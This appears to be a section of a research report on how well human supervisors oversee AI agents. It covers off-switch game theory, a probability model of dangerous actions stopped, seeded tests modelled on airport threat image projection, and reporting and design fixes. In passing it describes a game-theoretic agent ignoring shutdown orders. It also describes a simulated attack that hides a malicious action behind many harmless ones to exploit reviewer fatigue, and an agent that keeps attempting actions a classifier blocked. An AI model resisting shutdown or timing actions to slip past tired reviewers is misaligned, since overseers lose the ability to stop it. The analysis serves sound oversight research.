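Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that people make mistakes. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. They also analysed a "noisily rational" human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. Anthropic's testers were less reliable than that, since they approved plainly dangerous commands.

Later papers relaxed other assumptions. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, found that when each question takes time, the agent's best policy is sometimes to act without asking. When the game runs for many rounds, an agent that has made a bad proposal may also ignore an order to shut down, because staying on lets it propose something better. Giving the supervisor a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game, removes this conflict. This is a reason to give supervisors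 a pause control as well as a stop control.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the human rational but limits what the human knows. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files that suits either the old or the new version of an operating system. Only the human knows which version is running, and only the assistant knows which code it has. Code for the new version crashes the old system, while code for the old version merely fails on the new one. The average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks before running the code, and 1.75 if it asks only about new code and runs old code without asking. Always asking does worse because the human has to answer without knowing which code the assistant has, much as users do when a prompt names a script but doesn't show its contents.

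According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing an imperfectly rational human must still be uncertain about what the human wants if it is to leave the off switch alone. However, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot with too much uncertainty asks the human so often that it is no longer useful.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied whether a learning agent would come to avoid interruptions. Their example is a robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, staff shut the robot down and carry it inside, which gives it a reason to stay indoors. They proved that Q-learning, a common learning method, can be interrupted repeatedly and still learn to behave as if it won't be interrupted again. Sarsa, another method, needs a small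 change to achieve this.

This result holds even if the supervisor is slow or inattentive, because the model covers only what happens after someone presses the button. The model therefore doesn't predict whether anyone will press it in time. The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover permanent harm, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

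In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) prove that an agent will leave its user no worse off on average if it obeys requests to shut down, shutting it down does no harm, and the human is "vigilant". A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, given what the human knows. Engineers can check the first two conditions largely by testing the software, but they can check vigilance only by testing people as they use it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that constant supervision may be impractical.

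*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) includes the cost of attention. At each step the agent chooses whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. Under certain conditions on the costs and rewards, an agent that gains by acting more independently cannot make the human worse off. But the game doesn't let the human override an agent that hasn't asked, and in the main experiment a language model played the human. The experiment shows that two models can learn to coordinate, but it doesn't test how carefully a person would read a request after many earlier ones.

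### Calculating the share of failures stopped

An assessor can estimate this share by multiplying four probabilities, each of which applies only to the cases that got through the step before:

P(stopped) = P(shown) × P(recognised, if shown) × P(in time, if recognised) × P(correct response, if in time)

The table gives values for a coding agent that asks for approval.

| Step | Probability | Where the value comes from |
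|---|---|---|
| The dangerous action produces a prompt | 0.9 | Illustrative |
| The supervisor recognises the danger | 0.136, or 0.05 after 50 or more prompts | Measured in Anthropic's tester study |
| The answer comes before the deadline | 0.8 | Illustrative |
| The response is correct and prevents the harm | 0.95 | Illustrative |

The product is 0.9 × 0.136 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.093, so the supervisor stops about 9% of dangerous actions. Late in a long session, the product falls to 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.034, or about 3%.

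To count as catching the command, Anthropic's testers had to recognise it and refuse it, so the measured value of 0.136 already includes the decision to refuse. The last step should therefore cover only what can go wrong after a refusal, such as the agent reaching the same harmful result by another route. An assessor who also included failures to refuse in the last step would count them twice.

Changing one value at a time shows which step matters most.

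| Change to the first calculation | Share stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 9.3% |
| A quarter of dangerous actions occur with prompts switched off (shown = 0.75) | 7.8% |
| Every dangerous action produces a prompt | 10.3% |
| The action waits until someone answers (in time = 1) | 11.6% |
| All three illustrative values are 1 | 13.6% |
| Supervisors recognise 60% of dangers | 41% |

Even if all three guesses were far too pessimistic, the result could not exceed 13.6%. Better evidence about recognition would therefore help much more than better evidence about the other steps. The 60% in the last row comes from Yan's plainly worded prompts, which concerned milder actions, so the row indicates what clearer prompts might achieve but is not a forecast.

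Multiplying average recognition and response rates from separate studies can give a badly wrong estimate, because the supervisors who recognise a danger may not be the ones who answer quickly. Suppose half of supervisors read carefully, recognise 90% of dangers and answer 30% of prompts in time. The other half skim, recognise 10% of dangers and always answer in time. The average recognition rate is 50% and the average timely response rate is 65%, so multiplying them gives 32.5%. The true share of dangers recognised and answered in time is (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1) / 2 = 18.5%. The assessor can avoid this error by measuring how often supervisors answer in time when they have recognised the danger.

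The timeliness value should come from the full distribution of response times, including any wait while the supervisor deals with other agents. When a supervisor has to interrupt without being asked, "shown" means that a sign of trouble appears where the supervisor would look. Recognition then needs a new measurement, because the 13.6% figure comes from people who were given a prompt.

An attacker can also choose when to attempt a malicious action. Turan used his assumed fatigue curve to simulate an attack that hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the malicious action was approved 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. At 26%, the attack did not succeed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. Real reviewers may tire differently, but the late-session figure of 3% is the more prudent estimate where an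 attack is possible.

### Planting failures to test the estimate

A seeded test plants a harmless failure to measure whether the supervisor catches it. Airports have used such tests for years through threat image projection, in which X-ray machines add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to pictures of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the machine immediately reveals whether it had added a false image. The screener then has to examine the bag again without that image.

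*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. A reliability of 0.7 means 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners and the rest is due to chance.

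Buser and colleagues cite advice that tests with consequences for individuals should reach at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, gives the reliability of a test *k* times as long as one with reliability *r*:

new reliability = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

If a test of 100 images measures a screener's performance with a reliability of 0.7, it would take about 170 images to reach 0.8 and 390 to reach 0.9. The airport planted images in 2.9% of bags, so a screener would have to check more than 13,000 bags to see 390 of them. An employer therefore needs far more data to identify its weakest reviewers than to measure how well they do as a group.

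High scores on planted images would mean little if screeners missed real weapons. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. In almost 1,200 of these tests, screeners who did better on planted images were more likely to catch the real item. Earlier evidence was mixed. Buser and colleagues cite a study that found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another. Screeners at one airport also judged about a third of the images to be unrealistic.

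For an AI agent, the simplest seeded test changes only the text of an approval prompt, as Anthropic's study did, so that approving it runs nothing. Four features would bring the result closer to real supervision:

- **Unannounced timing.** Supervisors may know that tests happen, but not when. TSA's *Covert Testing*, a web page of the US Transportation Security Administration, describes tests at American airports that local managers learned of only after they had begun.
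- **Realistic rarity.** Planted dangers should be about as rare as real ones, because people miss more when targets are rare.
- **Long sessions.** The software should choose the moment at random, so that careless people who click quickly don't make up most of the late tests. Airports are a poor model here. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, EU rules limit screening to 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over longer periods.
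- **The supervisor's own work.** People who stand to lose their own files may read more carefully than paid testers.

The planted failures also have to resemble the range of real ones. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend a large library of items that represents what screeners need to detect. For a coding agent, the library might include deleted backups, leaked passwords and changes to the wrong customer's data. The test should also include harmless prompts that look alarming, because otherwise a supervisor who refuses everything gets a perfect score.

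### How many tests are enough

A supervisor must catch 59 planted failures in a row to support a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching *n* in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 59 (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049). Each miss raises the number of planted failures required.

| Claim to support with 95% confidence | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
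|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 tests | 46 tests | 61 tests |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 tests | 93 tests | 124 tests |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 tests | 473 tests | 628 tests |

The organisation should fix the number of tests in advance, because the confidence level no longer holds if it keeps testing until the result looks good enough. It should also expect some good supervisors to fail, since someone with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of catching 59 in a row.

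These numbers are hard to reach when planted dangers are as rare as real ones. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is a planted danger and a developer answers 100 prompts a day, 59 tests take 590 working days. Spreading the tests over many developers solves this but measures only the group's average miss rate. That average is 5% if nine developers never miss and one misses half the time. Early and late prompts also need separate totals, since catching 59 planted dangers in the first ten minutes is no evidence of how a developer will perform in the fourth hour.

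Disproving a claimed catch rate takes far less effort than confirming it. If a supervisor really catches 95% of failures, the chance of missing two of the first three is less than 1%. If supervisors catch only about one danger in seven, as in Anthropic's study, a pilot study with a few dozen people will almost certainly show it.

### How frequent testing changes the result

An organisation that wants test results quickly might plant a danger in 1 of every 50 prompts. If 1 in 1,000 prompts contains a real danger, there are 20 planted dangers for every real one. Supervisors learn to expect dangerous commands and watch for them more closely, so the test overstates how many they would catch without it. A supervisor who notices a real danger also has good reason to think it is another test.

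Airports partly want this effect. They plant images in 1% to 4% of bags so that screeners see threats more often, and the immediate feedback may keep screeners motivated. Because the planting never stops, the catch rate reflects screeners' normal working conditions. A company could do the same with approval prompts, but it would have to keep planting test prompts after the assessment. If it tested heavily for a month and then stopped, the measured rate would probably overstate the catch rate in later months.

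Frequent tests also add to the number of prompts, which may itself make supervisors less careful. One compromise is to combine regular, easy-to-make planted prompts with occasional realistic covert tests, as airports do. The covert tests check whether scores on the planted prompts reflect how well supervisors handle real problems.

### What to report

A single catch rate can hide a supervisor who is quick at first and useless after lunch, or one who stops everything. A useful report would contain at least:

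- the median, 95th and 99th percentile of response time, measured until the system has actually stopped, with people who never responded counted as too slow
- the catch rate by session length, with the number of tests behind each figure
- needless interventions per 1,000 harmless actions, and the work they cost
- the share of requests that nobody answered, and what the system did next

It should also state how much of the time supervision was switched off, and which parts of the estimate are guesses.

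### What to change when the figure is too low

In the coding example, pausing by default until a supervisor responds raises the share of dangerous actions stopped only from 9.3% to 11.6%, because most supervisors would still approve them if they had more time. If supervisors recognised 90% of dangers, the same change would raise the share from 62% to 77%, so extra time helps more when supervisors can recognise the danger.

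Sending fewer requests could keep supervisors closer to their early-session performance. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. Using that rate in the calculation raises the share of dangerous commands stopped to 11.6%, from 3.4% late in a session. If the number of prompts caused the decline, fewer requests could recover some of that difference, but most dangerous commands would still get through. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding deliberate friction at important decisions. Seeded tests before and after these changes would show whether they work.

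Undo lets people repair some of the harm they failed to prevent. Suppose someone notices 70% of the remaining harms while they are still reversible, and 90% of the attempts to reverse them succeed. The share of harms stopped or repaired then rises from 9% to 66%. The 70% and 90% are illustrative, and undo does not help with a leaked password, but noticing that a database has disappeared is much easier than recognising the command that will delete it.

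A second check can help even more if it doesn't share the supervisor's weaknesses. The automated check in Anthropic's study blocked 89% of the commands. But according to Anthropic, if the check blocks the agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user then becomes the main safeguard, perhaps hours into the work, after the agent has repeatedly tried something the check classed as risky. The user may be more alert after so many blocks, or may just want the job finished. An assessor should test this situation separately.

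### What carries over from cars and hospitals

Takeover times measured in driving studies do not apply to AI agents, because a driver has to respond before reaching an obstacle, whereas an agent can usually hold a command for as long as the supervisor needs.

Some software supervisors have the same problem as drivers, because their system keeps acting while they think. Unlike car makers, designers of these systems can slow them down. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) slowed down Atari games that AI agents were learning to play. For four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a game and blocked moves that would cause a "catastrophe", such as shooting the player's own defences. The team then trained software to imitate these decisions and ran the game at normal speed. In two games the agents caused no catastrophes. In a third, where the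 dangers were more varied, the rate fell by a factor of 50 but not to zero.

Slowing the game gave the person time to respond but did not reduce how much they had to watch. Saunders and colleagues estimated that other Atari games would need years of human time. They also chose catastrophes that a player could avoid at the last moment, so the person only needed to recognise immediate danger. An agent may make a mistake many steps before it causes harm, and pausing just before the harm would then be too late to correct the plan.

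Findings about attention are more likely to transfer to agent supervision, because they concern the person more than the machine. Rare targets and unreliable warnings have had similar effects on people in several settings. They probably have the same effects on people reviewing approval prompts, and Anthropic's results suggest they do. Researchers still need to measure the size of each effect in people supervising agents.

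The hospital evidence applies less fully to supervising agents. Nurses apparently used what they knew about the patient and the danger to choose which alarms to answer first. A developer might be just as selective, but only if the prompt shows which action is dangerous. Hospitals also can't easily test staff with fake emergencies, since a false cardiac arrest takes them away from real patients. Changing the words in a prompt takes a few seconds, so companies that run agents have less excuse for guessing how supervisors will respond.

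Pausing can do harm even when the agent is software. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave customers unable to use either copy, and a trading system that stops still holds whatever it has bought. Carey and Everitt's condition that shutdown must do no harm should therefore be tested at each stage of a task. If stopping during a stage would cause damage, the agent should ask the supervisor before starting it, while waiting is still harmless.
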